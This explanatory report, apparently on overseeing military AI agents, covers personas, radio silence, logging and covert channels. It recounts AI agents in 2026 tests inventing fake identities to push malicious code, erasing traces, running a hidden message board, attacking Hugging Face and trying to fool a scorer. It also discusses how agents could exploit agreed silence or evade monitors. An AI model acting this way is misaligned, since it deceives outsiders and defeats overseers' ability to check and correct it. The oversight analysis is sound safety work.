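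Force could also mislead colleagues with accurate records. In 2014, he seized the account of a California man at a digital currency exchange, without any legal basis that Gambaryan could find. The account held about $37,000 in cash and $297,000 in digital currencies. Force copied his supervisor on an email about the cash. He filled in a form for the digital currencies, but told the DEA employee responsible to keep it out of the tracking system for a few months. A colleague who checked the system during that time would have found an accurate record of the cash, which was only about a ninth of what Force had seized. An AI agent that writes its own mission summaries could mislead a commander in the same way, by leaving out important facts even though every sentence is true.

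Some personas belong to real people. In January 2013, the task force arrested Curtis Green, a Silk Road customer support worker, and he let the agents take over his administrator account. Bridges used this access to reset other users' passwords and steal about 20,000 bitcoin, then worth about $350,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Secret Service Agent Sentenced to 71 Months*. Ulbricht traced the theft to Green's account and asked Nob to have Green killed. The task force faked the murder, and Bridges was supposed to help with the photographs.

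Ulbricht could see that somebody had used Green's account, but not that several officers had the login. Copies of an AI agent that share a persona would create the same uncertainty about who was writing. The militia should see only one dealer, but the unit needs its own record of which copy wrote each message.

Investigators eventually worked out what Force and Bridges had done by using records that neither man controlled. The FBI had a copy of the Silk Road's server, which held messages from Nob and French Maid. Bitcoin payments appear in a public ledger, and the exchanges knew their customers' names. Nob and French Maid also used the same outdated version of the encryption software. By chance, the DEA's own files included a screen recording of somebody typing a message from the Death From Above account. A military unit investigating its AI agent might have no such outside records. The militia,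 or a foreign platform with no reason to help, would hold the other copies of the dealer's conversations.

### Reviewing how an operator uses a persona

Private companies with no duty to supervise Force made some of the most persistent checks on him. In October 2013, the currency exchange Bitstamp rejected the documents for his DEA-issued undercover identity as not genuine, so he opened an account in his own name. Bitstamp asked further questions when he tried to withdraw about $96,000. In April 2014 it blocked him after noticing that he connected through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Force explained that he did not particularly want the "NSA looking over my shoulder", which a manager found a strange remark for a government official.

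Bitstamp nonetheless released about $201,000 after it spoke to another federal agent, Bridges. Asking for a second opinion was sensible, but Bridges had stolen from the same market. A commander who uses one copy of an AI model to review another runs a similar risk, since both may share the same fault. Venmo handled its part better by refusing to act on the subpoena and reporting it to Force's superiors.

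Better personas would weaken these outside checks. Some online services now ask for a selfie video to prove a customer is real, and JSOC's wish list included convincing selfie videos. An exchange that could not tell Nob's documents from real ones would have had no reason to insist on Force's own name, which later helped investigators connect him with the money.

The agency's own reviewers have more messages to check than they can read. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs 200 personas that each send 50 messages a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each message can read 960 of the 10,000 in an eight-hour day. If ten of the 10,000 involve misuse of a persona and she picks messages at random, she has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only one does, her chance of seeing it is below 10 percent.

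Reading every message before it goes out would solve the sampling problem, but Special Operations Command wants automation because people cannot keep pace with online discussion. Software could screen all 10,000 messages and pass any unusual ones to the reviewer, but neither the software nor the reviewer can check an account missing from the list. If the DEA had sampled Force's undercover messages in 2013, it would have seen those he sent as Nob and missed those he sent as French Maid.

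### Retiring a persona

When a persona's mission ends, the unit must decide what happens to the accounts, the history and the credentials. Bridges' second theft shows how a government agency can handle most of this properly and still fail at the end.

In November 2014, Bridges obtained a warrant to seize about 1,600 bitcoin from accounts at Bitstamp. He created the wallet that received them and saved its private key, which is all anyone needs to move the bitcoin, on a disc. He then put the disc in the Secret Service's evidence vault, where the inventory listed nobody else as having handled it. But Bridges could have copied the key before he handed the disc in, and a copy would work as well as the original, as an affidavit in the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Search and Seizure Warrant* (2016) points out.

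Bridges resigned in March 2015, and prosecutors charged him a week later. On April 8, the Secret Service's forfeiture staff warned the San Francisco prosecution team that he could still access the money. The team advised the agency to move it to a new wallet, and the agency confirmed that it would but never did. On July 28, after Bridges had signed a plea agreement for the earlier theft, someone emptied the wallet. The agency found out on December 14, when it tried to return some of the bitcoin under a court order. Bridges later admitted to the theft, according to the US Department of Justice.

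Nobody replaced the key, even though the Secret Service knew who had created it and that he was facing charges for stealing bitcoin. An AI agent can similarly retain a credential, for example by writing the dealer's password into notes that later copies of the agent read. Telling the agent to delete its notes would destroy evidence, and the unit could not be sure that every copy was gone. The unit would do better to change the password, which it can do only if it controls the account. Changing it would end the agent's access and preserve the messages for an auditor.

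### Personas that agents made without being asked

In July 2026, AI agents created personas, used them on a real person and left accounts behind for other agents, without being told to do so. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The staff had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

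AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. One account posed as another human user endorsing the change, according to an AISI passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

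Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI believes it did so to complete a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, but it still went outside the rules. The instructions did not explicitly forbid manipulating people, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed such a ban.

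This is good evidence that an agent can produce working personas when nobody has issued it any, but weaker evidence of how often that would happen. Nine runs in 43 is about 21 percent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also cannot tell when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The publicly available versions of these models have their filters switched on, although an armed force might want some of those filters off for the same reason AISI did.

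The test had no military mission, and the people the agent set out to deceive were outsiders. AISI saw no attempt by the agent to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. The edits on GitHub came closest to concealment from an overseer, since they changed what a later reader of the page would see. But AISI's staff could reconstruct what the agent had done from transcripts of the runs, while Force's superiors had no equivalent record of Nob's encrypted messages.

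AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and the transcripts helped only after someone had a reason to read them. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, which the agent was using to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They reacted quickly because nothing in the test required that kind of traffic. The same alert would have been routine in a unit that had given its agent an anonymous connection for a mission.

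## Radio silence and lost communications as gaps in supervision

AISI's security staff caught the agent in their test because it was sending data by an unusual route. An agent under radio silence sends nothing, so its supervisors have no traffic to examine until contact resumes.

Armed forces go silent because anyone with a suitable receiver can detect a transmission, even if they cannot read it. Two receivers in different places can each take a bearing on the signal, and the bearings cross at the sender. Radar reveals its position in the same way. Emissions control (EMCON) can therefore restrict radar and other emissions as well as messages. An order may forbid radar but allow short radio messages, or it may forbid every transmission.

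### Chosen and imposed silence

Emission control (EMCON) restricts what a force transmits. A radio receiver emits very little signal, so a silent vessel can usually still receive orders. The commander who ordered the silence also knows when it began and can end it.

An enemy jams a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Noise near the vessel drowns out the orders sent to it, and noise near headquarters drowns out the vessel's reports. Neither end may know whether the other is still transmitting. Distance and water can also cut the link, but planners can usually predict when.

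| Cause of silence | Can orders reach the agent? | Can the agent report an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| EMCON | Usually | Yes, at the risk of revealing its position |
| Jamming | Often not | Perhaps, if it moves out of range |
| Distance | Only through a satellite or other relay | Only through a relay |
| Water | Slowly, and only near the surface | Yes, once it raises an antenna |

The Marine Corps is testing its network of agents for small units that have lost contact with command, whereas the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to be nearly silent by design.

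A vessel keeping deliberate radio silence can also lose the ability to transmit without anyone at headquarters noticing. If its transmitter breaks at two in the morning, during a silence that lasts until eight, headquarters will learn of the fault six hours late.

### A silent mission from start to finish

Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed boat controlled by an AI agent to watch a shipping lane for minelayers. The boat leaves port in the afternoon, goes silent at 20:00 and reports again at 08:00.

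Before departure, the supervisor can change any part of the plan and ask the agent how it understands its orders. An agent may read an order differently from the officer who wrote it. Sahoo (2026) suggests a test for this in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposed framework for governing military AI agents. Operators write sample orders and record what each one means. Testers then give the agent these orders along with false intelligence reports and fake sensor data, and score how far its reading departs from the recorded meaning. The test is especially useful before a silent mission, because nobody may notice a misunderstanding until morning.

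The staff then store limits on board, such as a patrol area, an end time, a list of permitted tools and instructions for foreseeable trouble. Sahoo wants software outside the agent's own planning to enforce such limits, so that the agent cannot reason its way around them.

A supervisor can infer a good deal from reliable limits even when no report arrives. At 10 knots, the boat could be up to 120 nautical miles from its last known position by morning, somewhere in a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles. If its software confines it to a box 20 miles by 10, the supervisor has only 200 square miles to consider. But he is relying on the software, because no report confirms that the boat stayed in the box.

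An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 1,440 actions in the 12 silent hours. If its supervisor checked it every 15 minutes, it would take only 30 between checks. The count shows how far the agent can move from the situation its supervisor last saw. It is a poor measure of danger, since 1,400 of those actions may be readings of a radar warning receiver and one may cause a collision.

Headquarters can still broadcast an order during the silence, but it will get no acknowledgment and may be relying on outdated information. Sahoo calls this state divergence. For example, headquarters might order the boat home through a northern channel where the agent saw mines at midnight. The agent would have to disobey, take the risk or break radio silence to explain.

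When contact returns at 08:00, the agent sends a summary of its beliefs, plan, commitments and intended next steps. The supervisor can correct the plan from then on. Checking every action at 30 seconds each would take another 12 hours, so in practice he starts from the agent's own summary.

A later review can compare that account with other evidence, such as satellite images, other ships' sightings and the boat's fuel gauge. If the boat burned enough fuel for 150 miles and its log shows 90, reviewers should ask why. This comparison requires the boat to have kept a record during the silence and disclosed it afterward, and it can affect only later missions.

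### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that act without an operator. Its 2012 version explicitly addressed lost contact with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense required designers to ensure that such a weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage new targets by itself if its communications degraded or failed.

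The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that rule. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure, a list that Human Rights Watch (2023) notes is repeated from 2012. It has a general rule that weapons must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator, so a weapon that has no contact with its operator can only end the engagement.

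Dropping the rule may have changed less than it seems. A weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text still requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the Pentagon no longer explicitly tells designers to prevent weapons from choosing new targets by accident when the link fails. Designers have only the general duty to minimize failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

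Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. An armed version of the patrol boat would probably not qualify while silent, because its operator could send a stop order but would not know when to send it. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. US law now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver issued under the directive, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

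None of this applies to the boat if it is unarmed, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It would therefore not cover ECHOTRIBBLE or an agent that runs online personas. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should also treat the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system. That would bring more AI agents under the directive, but not those that only watch or listen.

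On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. As of early November, no revised text appears to be public, though one may exist. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the relevant rules may stay secret.

The memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies, including unarmed and cyber systems. It calls for AI designed to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed. By that definition, the supervisor has little control of the boat between 20:00 and 08:00. A correction at 08:00 comes too late for anything the boat did at midnight, even if a more lenient reading would accept monitoring after the fact.

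Silence also matters more as people let AI systems start actions themselves. In targeting doctrine revised in April, the Pentagon anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A system that needs a person to start each action stops when contact is lost, but one that a person only monitors can keep acting unmonitored. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with a long silence unless the human makes those decisions before it begins.

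Good communications do not guarantee monitoring either. When the GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

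### Measuring how old the supervisor's picture is

Sahoo proposes two measures that could apply to the patrol boat. Synchronization freshness is the time since the agent last reported its state and the operator confirmed it:

SF(t) = t − t_last

Here *t* is the present time and *t_last* is the time of the last successful exchange. Despite the name, a higher value means older information.

Sahoo's worked example uses checkpoints every 15 minutes. If an agent misses one, or the operator cannot confirm it, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact returns. The boat's 12 hours include 48 checkpoints, counting the one at 08:00. The boat misses the first at 20:15, after 30 actions, and the remaining 1,410 actions fall under the restriction. It could probably keep watching, since Sahoo counts reading data as fully reversible. A mission that involved laying a sensor, jamming a radar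 or firing a weapon would effectively end.

The rest of the framework would stop even the watching. Sahoo turns six measures of human control into scores between 0 and 1, and the lowest becomes the overall score. A low overall score automatically reduces what the agent may do, however good the other five are. The formula for the freshness score is

n5(t) = max(1 − SF(t) / SF_max, 0)

where *SF_max* is the gap at which the score reaches zero. Sahoo does not fix its value. Suppose that it is 75 minutes, which keeps an agent at full autonomy as long as it meets its 15-minute checkpoints. The table shows what happens if every other score stays high. (The separate rule on missed checkpoints already restricts the agent from the second row on.)

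| Minutes since last exchange | Freshness score | Effect of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 1.0 to 0.8 | Normal operation |
| 15 to 30 | 0.8 to 0.6 | More frequent checks by the operator |
| 30 to 45 | 0.6 to 0.4 | Reversible actions only |
| 45 to 60 | 0.4 to 0.2 | Self-preservation, with permission needed for each action |
| Over 60 | Below 0.2 | A preset safe behavior, such as returning to base or powering down |

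The boat would give up its mission soon after 21:00, even though it had done nothing wrong. A larger *SF_max* would keep it at sea. With *SF_max* set to 15 hours, the boat would barely avoid the safe behavior until morning, and staying in normal operation throughout would require slightly more than 60 hours. But at 60 hours, an unplanned two-hour silence would lower the score only from 1 to about 0.97, so the measure would be of little use for its original purpose of warning that contact has been lost.

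An enemy could also exploit a strict rule by jamming the link long enough to block a checkpoint, restricting the boat without attacking it. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds or varying them at random, though neither would help much against a jammer that stays on.

One possible repair is to measure lateness from the next planned contact:

L(t) = max(0, t − t_due)

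During the agreed silence, *t_due* is 08:00, so lateness stays at zero all night and grows only if the boat misses its morning report. While the boat is supposed to be in contact, *t_due* is the next 15-minute checkpoint, so an unplanned silence in the afternoon still raises an alarm quickly. With this repair, the supervisor can tell when a silence has gone on too long, but not what the agent is doing during the agreed silence.

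### A limit that works without contact

Sahoo's irreversibility budget fits those hours better. Each action *a* has a score ι(a) from 0, for something the agent can completely undo, to 1, for something it cannot undo at all. The agent's software adds up the scores as it works:

I_C(t) = ι(a_1) + ι(a_2) + … + ι(a_t)

Here *t* counts actions. When the total *I_C* reaches *I_B*, the budget the commander sets, the agent must pause and ask a human for authorization to continue. The software can track this total on board, so the limit still works during radio silence.

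In Sahoo's example, each agent has a budget of 5.0. If 1,400 of the boat's actions use none of it and the other 40 use 0.05 each, the boat returns with 3.0 left. If every action uses 0.01, the budget runs out after 500 actions, at ten past midnight. Nobody can then authorize more without breaking radio silence, so the commander has to decide before departure whether the boat should wait, go home or transmit if that happens.

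The budget does little to prevent a single terrible act. Sahoo gives a weapons release authorization a score of 1, so a budget of 5.0 would permit five of them before the pause. The formula checks only the total already spent, so an agent at 4.9 could still take another action with a score of 1. Sahoo asks agents to show their planned actions and projected use of the budget in advance, but a plan can change during 12 hours without contact. The onboard limits would have to forbid the most serious actions outright, or at least add each action's score to the total before allowing it.

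The budget also has to operate separately from the overall score. One of the six scores is the fraction of the budget that remains, and when it drops below 0.6, the framework freezes the budget and allows only reversible actions. With a budget of 5.0, this happens once the agent has used more than 2.0, so a commander who means to grant 5.0 actually grants about 2.0.

Somebody also has to assign the scores, and an action that is harmless in port may be serious at sea. An agent can turn its navigation lights back on within a second, but that will not help if a fishing boat has already hit it in the dark. The count can be trusted only if the software that keeps it is reliable. Sahoo would have the purchasing agency verify before deployment that an agent cannot bypass the budget, which matters more when nobody can check the total for 12 hours.

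The framework is a proposal that has had no field trials, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. Sahoo illustrates the framework with a scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and never lose contact with their commander.

### When the agent chooses the silence

A commander set the hours of the patrol boat's silence, but an agent might also have permission to go silent when it judges that the mission requires it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents built on language models that can decide when to seek human input and can rebuild their intermediate goals when a communications blackout upsets the plan. The paper is mainly about agents that combine sensor data and help manage battles, and it notes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them. But an agent with that much initiative could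 easily take over decisions about when to transmit.

There is a good military reason to allow it. If the boat detects a hostile patrol at 17:00, it may have no time to wait for permission, and the request could reveal the boat's presence.

Silence is weaker evidence of evasion when agents can choose when to report. Suppose that on a fixed schedule, an honest agent misses 2 percent of its reports because of faults or jamming, while an agent evading its supervisors misses 50 percent. A missed report is then 25 times as likely from the evasive agent. If the agents can instead choose when to report, and the honest one is silent 60 percent of the time for good tactical reasons and the evasive one 90 percent, silence is only 1.5 times as likely from the evasive agent. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will fall whenever honest agents have many legitimate reasons to be silent.

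A reporting schedule helps supervisors detect unscheduled silence, but not misuse of the silence they have agreed to. An agent that wants to hide an action can take it at midnight, during the agreed silence, and still report on time at 08:00.

Even an agent that is not hostile to its supervisors might deliberately go silent if it is trying to complete a mission and expects headquarters to call it off, because silence makes completion more likely. It might also stop listening, or treat a faint recall order as too garbled to follow. The agents in AISI's test deceived strangers to finish a task, so this kind of motive is plausible, although AISI did not test whether an agent would ignore a recall.

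Afterward, the supervisor can't tell from the silence alone why the boat stopped communicating. The boat may have been hiding from an enemy, an enemy may have jammed it, its antenna may have failed, or the agent controlling it may have wanted to avoid an order. Other ships might have recorded the jamming, and a technician can test the antenna, but only the boat's sensors may have detected a hostile patrol. In that case the agent's record is the main evidence for its explanation, and even an honest agent could have mistaken something else for a patrol.

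A commander can reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance when the boat may go silent. The boat might be allowed to stop transmitting for up to two hours if its sensors detect a military radar and separate equipment records the signal. Where it is safe, the boat could first send a short coded message giving the reason for the silence and its planned end. Both measures give a reviewer something specific to check, but they don't settle who should have the authority to permit the silence.

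Headquarters can also test whether a silent boat is still receiving orders. Sahoo proposes checking whether an agent still responds to correction by sending it small, harmless orders that look like routine commands. Headquarters could broadcast one at an unpredictable time during the night, such as an order to turn a secondary camera by ten degrees at 03:12, and check the camera's footage after the boat returns. If the footage shows the turn at 03:12, the boat was receiving orders and followed that one. If it doesn't, the reviewer would still have to determine whether the boat failed to receive the order or received it and didn't follow it, starting with the recordings from its receiver.

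## Reduced logging and covert channels

The receiver's recordings can answer that question only if the boat kept them. A navy has good reason to practice log minimization, keeping as little data on board as possible, because an enemy who captured the boat could learn from its log which parts of the shipping lane the navy watches, when the boat reports and what its sensors can detect.

Records that identify people are more dangerous. Suppose the agent posing as a spare-parts dealer saves its conversations on a rented server in the militia's country, and a police officer who sympathizes with the militia copies the disk. The militia can now see which truckers talked to the dealer. It can also study how the agent asked its questions and look for the same habits in other accounts.

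Encryption hides the content of a message, but a phone company can still see that a trucker's phone connects to the same foreign server every Tuesday. A covert channel hides the connection too, usually by carrying the message inside something ordinary, such as the photographs in a seller's listings. People who use such a channel tend to keep few records of it, because a list of the messages would reveal it.

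The dealer's own side also needs records of the same conversations. If the dealer promised a trucker money, the commander has to know before the payment is due. Investigators need records to work out what went wrong, as Gambaryan did when he traced Force's thefts through messages and payments that Force could not erase. A court may need them to establish who sent a message, and the accused may need them to show that he did not send it. Good records also protect an honest unit. Without them, it cannot disprove a trucker's false claim that the dealer threatened his family.

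### Three ways to keep a record from an enemy

When a unit says that an operation leaves no logs, it could mean that nobody recorded any, that the logs are stored where the enemy can't reach them, or that somebody deleted them afterward.

| Practice | What an enemy finds on captured equipment | What an inspector finds a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Never creating the record | Nothing | Nothing |
| Keeping it out of the enemy's reach | Nothing readable | The record, if its storage survived |
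| Destroying it after use | Everything not yet deleted | Nothing, unless a copy survived |

Keeping an AI agent's record out of the enemy's reach is the only approach that serves both the mission and the inspector. Destroying the record can be worse for both than it looks, because the enemy can read it until it is deleted, and the inspector then has nothing to review. The inspector also can't easily tell whether a record was deleted for security or to hide misconduct.

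A unit can keep a captor from reading its records by transmitting them home or by encrypting them on board, but both methods have drawbacks. An archive at home that holds the records of every secret mission is a tempting target, so the unit would want to use a different key for each mission.

ECHOTRIBBLE is a harder case because the agent would be running on the enemy's computers, where even an unreadable file could reveal the break-in. The Army could instead keep a full record on the last friendly machine that the agent's traffic passes through. That record would contain the agent's orders and reports, but not what it did in between.

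### Sealing a record as it is made

Encryption on board can also prevent the people and software running the mission from reading the record. An outside office, such as an inspector general's, creates a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt an entry, but only the office's private key can decrypt it. The patrol boat carries the public key, encrypts each entry as it writes it and deletes the readable version. Neither a captor nor the agent can then decrypt the entry.

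Somebody could still delete a locked entry or swap it for another, so the boat also gives each entry a seal that depends on everything before it:

s_i = H(s_(i−1), e_i)

Here *e_i* is the *i*-th locked entry, *s_i* is its seal, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. The office knows the starting value, *s_0*.

In a toy version, *H* multiplies the previous seal by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. With a starting value of 1 and the entries 12, 30 and 5, the seals are 19, 63 and 46. If somebody later changes the first entry to 13, the seals become 20, 70 and 95. An office that knows the last seal should be 46 can tell that the record has changed.

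A forger can easily cheat the toy hash function by changing the first entry to 13 and the second to 23, which gives 46 again. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

The office must also receive the latest seal by a route the forger doesn't control. Otherwise, he could change an entry and recalculate every seal after it. The boat can send its latest seal every minute in port but not during radio silence, so an intruder who takes over its software at midnight could rewrite every entry since 20:00.

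A secret key that changes with every entry closes most of this gap. The boat and the office start with the same key, *k_1*, and the boat includes the current key in each seal:

s_i = H(k_i, s_(i−1), e_i)

k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

After each entry, the boat calculates the next key and erases the old one. The intruder at midnight finds only the midnight key. He cannot run the hash backward to get the earlier keys, so he cannot forge the evening's seals. The office still has *k_1* and can recalculate every key. He can delete entries, but the office expects one for each of the boat's 1,440 actions and will notice if any are missing.

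A seal shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the boat sealed it, not that the boat recorded everything. If the agent leaves out an action, or the software records a false description of it, the office will still find every seal valid. This is one reason to deny the agent access to the recorder itself.

Outside evidence can reveal entries missing from a log. Suppose a coastal radar tracked the boat all night, and an inspector picks 100 of the boat's movements at random and looks for each one in the log. If the log omitted 5 percent of such movements, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. But the radar would not detect a message the agent sent or a file it copied.

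### Official business on Signal

A government can lose control of its records without anyone intending to run a covert channel, as a dispute over the messaging app Signal shows. Signal is a commercial app that encrypts messages so that only the devices in a conversation can read them. On March 15, 2025, specific details of US strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen appeared in a Signal group chat roughly two hours before the strikes began at about 13:45 Washington time.

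The DoD Inspector General (2025) examined whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others had followed the department's rules on Signal, classification and record retention. According to findings quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG’s Findings on Signalgate*, Hegseth used a personal phone and an "unapproved, unsecure network" at 11:44 to send the number of crewed US aircraft and their strike times. The inspector general concluded that this risked exposing sensitive information and could have harmed personnel and the mission.

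An encrypted app can fail as a security measure even if nobody breaks the encryption. The encryption protects messages on their way between phones, but someone who gets into one of the phones can read them.

The same arrangement makes it harder to retain records. The department can keep a copy of a message sent over a government system without relying on the sender, but an investigator seeking messages sent between personal phones depends much more on the people in the chat. One official told the inspectors that Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in a second chat, "Defense Team Huddle". Hegseth declined to provide any information about that chat, News From The States reported.

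The DoD inspector general made no recommendations about Signal in this report, saying that the records problems caused by commercial messaging apps are "a DoD-wide issue". A companion report released the same day summarized the department's policies and earlier oversight reports from March 2021 to October 2024. The department knew about the problem, because a previous report had called for better training of senior officials in record-retention rules.

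Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the mission was not compromised, according to News From The States. That responds to the security concern but does not address record retention, because a mission can succeed and still leave investigators without its records.

The duties to keep messages secret and to preserve records of them are compatible if the department supplies an app that encrypts messages in transit and places a copy in a protected archive. An AI agent allowed to choose its own app might, without any bad intent, pick one that leaves its unit with no copy, because it would compare apps by how well they keep messages from the enemy.

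### A message board among isolated agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a channel that AI agents had made to message each other. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all installed software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory. Agents could create folders there and list the folders that others had created, so they wrote messages in the folder names.

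Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

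Any place where one agent can write and another can read may serve as a channel, whatever its official purpose. For example, two military agents with separate missions and networks could still share a server that supplies software updates.

One agent called the board "a covert mailbox among agents", but the agents did little to disguise it. They started their messages with "zz", probably so that the messages would appear at the top of the store's listing, which was in reverse alphabetical order. Many of the messages were in abbreviated but recognizable English. A person who opened the listing could have seen that agents were asking each other for help.

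People did see signs of the agents' messaging. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, when an agent on a different task asked others to upload a missing file. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

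The agents' traffic then overloaded the store, which went down late on July 4. OpenAI kept the old store as evidence and gave the agents an empty one. At that point, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant. Tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had started a new board, using folder names instead of files.

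On July 20, after an alert about unusual account activity, OpenAI staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion independently and disclosed it four days earlier. A team at OpenAI had first seen the board in use nearly eight weeks before the shutdown, so the main failure was not recognizing its importance and not telling the people who could stop it.

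The channel also remained after individual agents finished. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A supervisor who stops an agent therefore also has to find anything it left for other agents.

### Orders from other agents

The board soon carried instructions as well as information. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted, sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agent also had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that were likely to make the volunteers fail their own tests.

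Agents sometimes treated the board as an authority. One agent had gained access to someone's email credentials and considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The second agent prevented a harmful act, but no human had put it in charge.

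Anyone could write under any name, so impersonation became a problem. After one agent accidentally posed as another, agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, much as the FBI logged Hanssen's searches without reading the logs.

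OpenAI thinks the agents learned some of this in training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and later found that some had also learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the habit. This explanation is plausible, but METR and Redwood did not investigate how the behavior arose.

### What the agents wanted

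According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag by exploiting one particular flaw. Many tasks were impossible to solve that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

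The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their runs, and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They set out to fool this scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

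The evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its code, and this interest was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. They say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding answers online.

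On either account, nobody had asked the agents to hide anything. They set up the board to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to escape human control.

### Whether they hid from their supervisors

The agents tried to hide things from automated systems. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts they examined expressed clear interest in tampering with their records. All the reasoning they saw about tampering was aimed at the scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The scorer and OpenAI's security checks both count as friendly monitors.

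The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. The clearest examples concerned outsiders. In one, an agent labeled malicious code as temporary diagnostics when submitting it to a private Hugging Face project. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

None of the agents told a human what other agents were doing, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One decided against it because its task did not include reporting exposed passwords. An agent can leave its supervisors uninformed without trying to deceive them, especially if it has no obvious way to report a problem.

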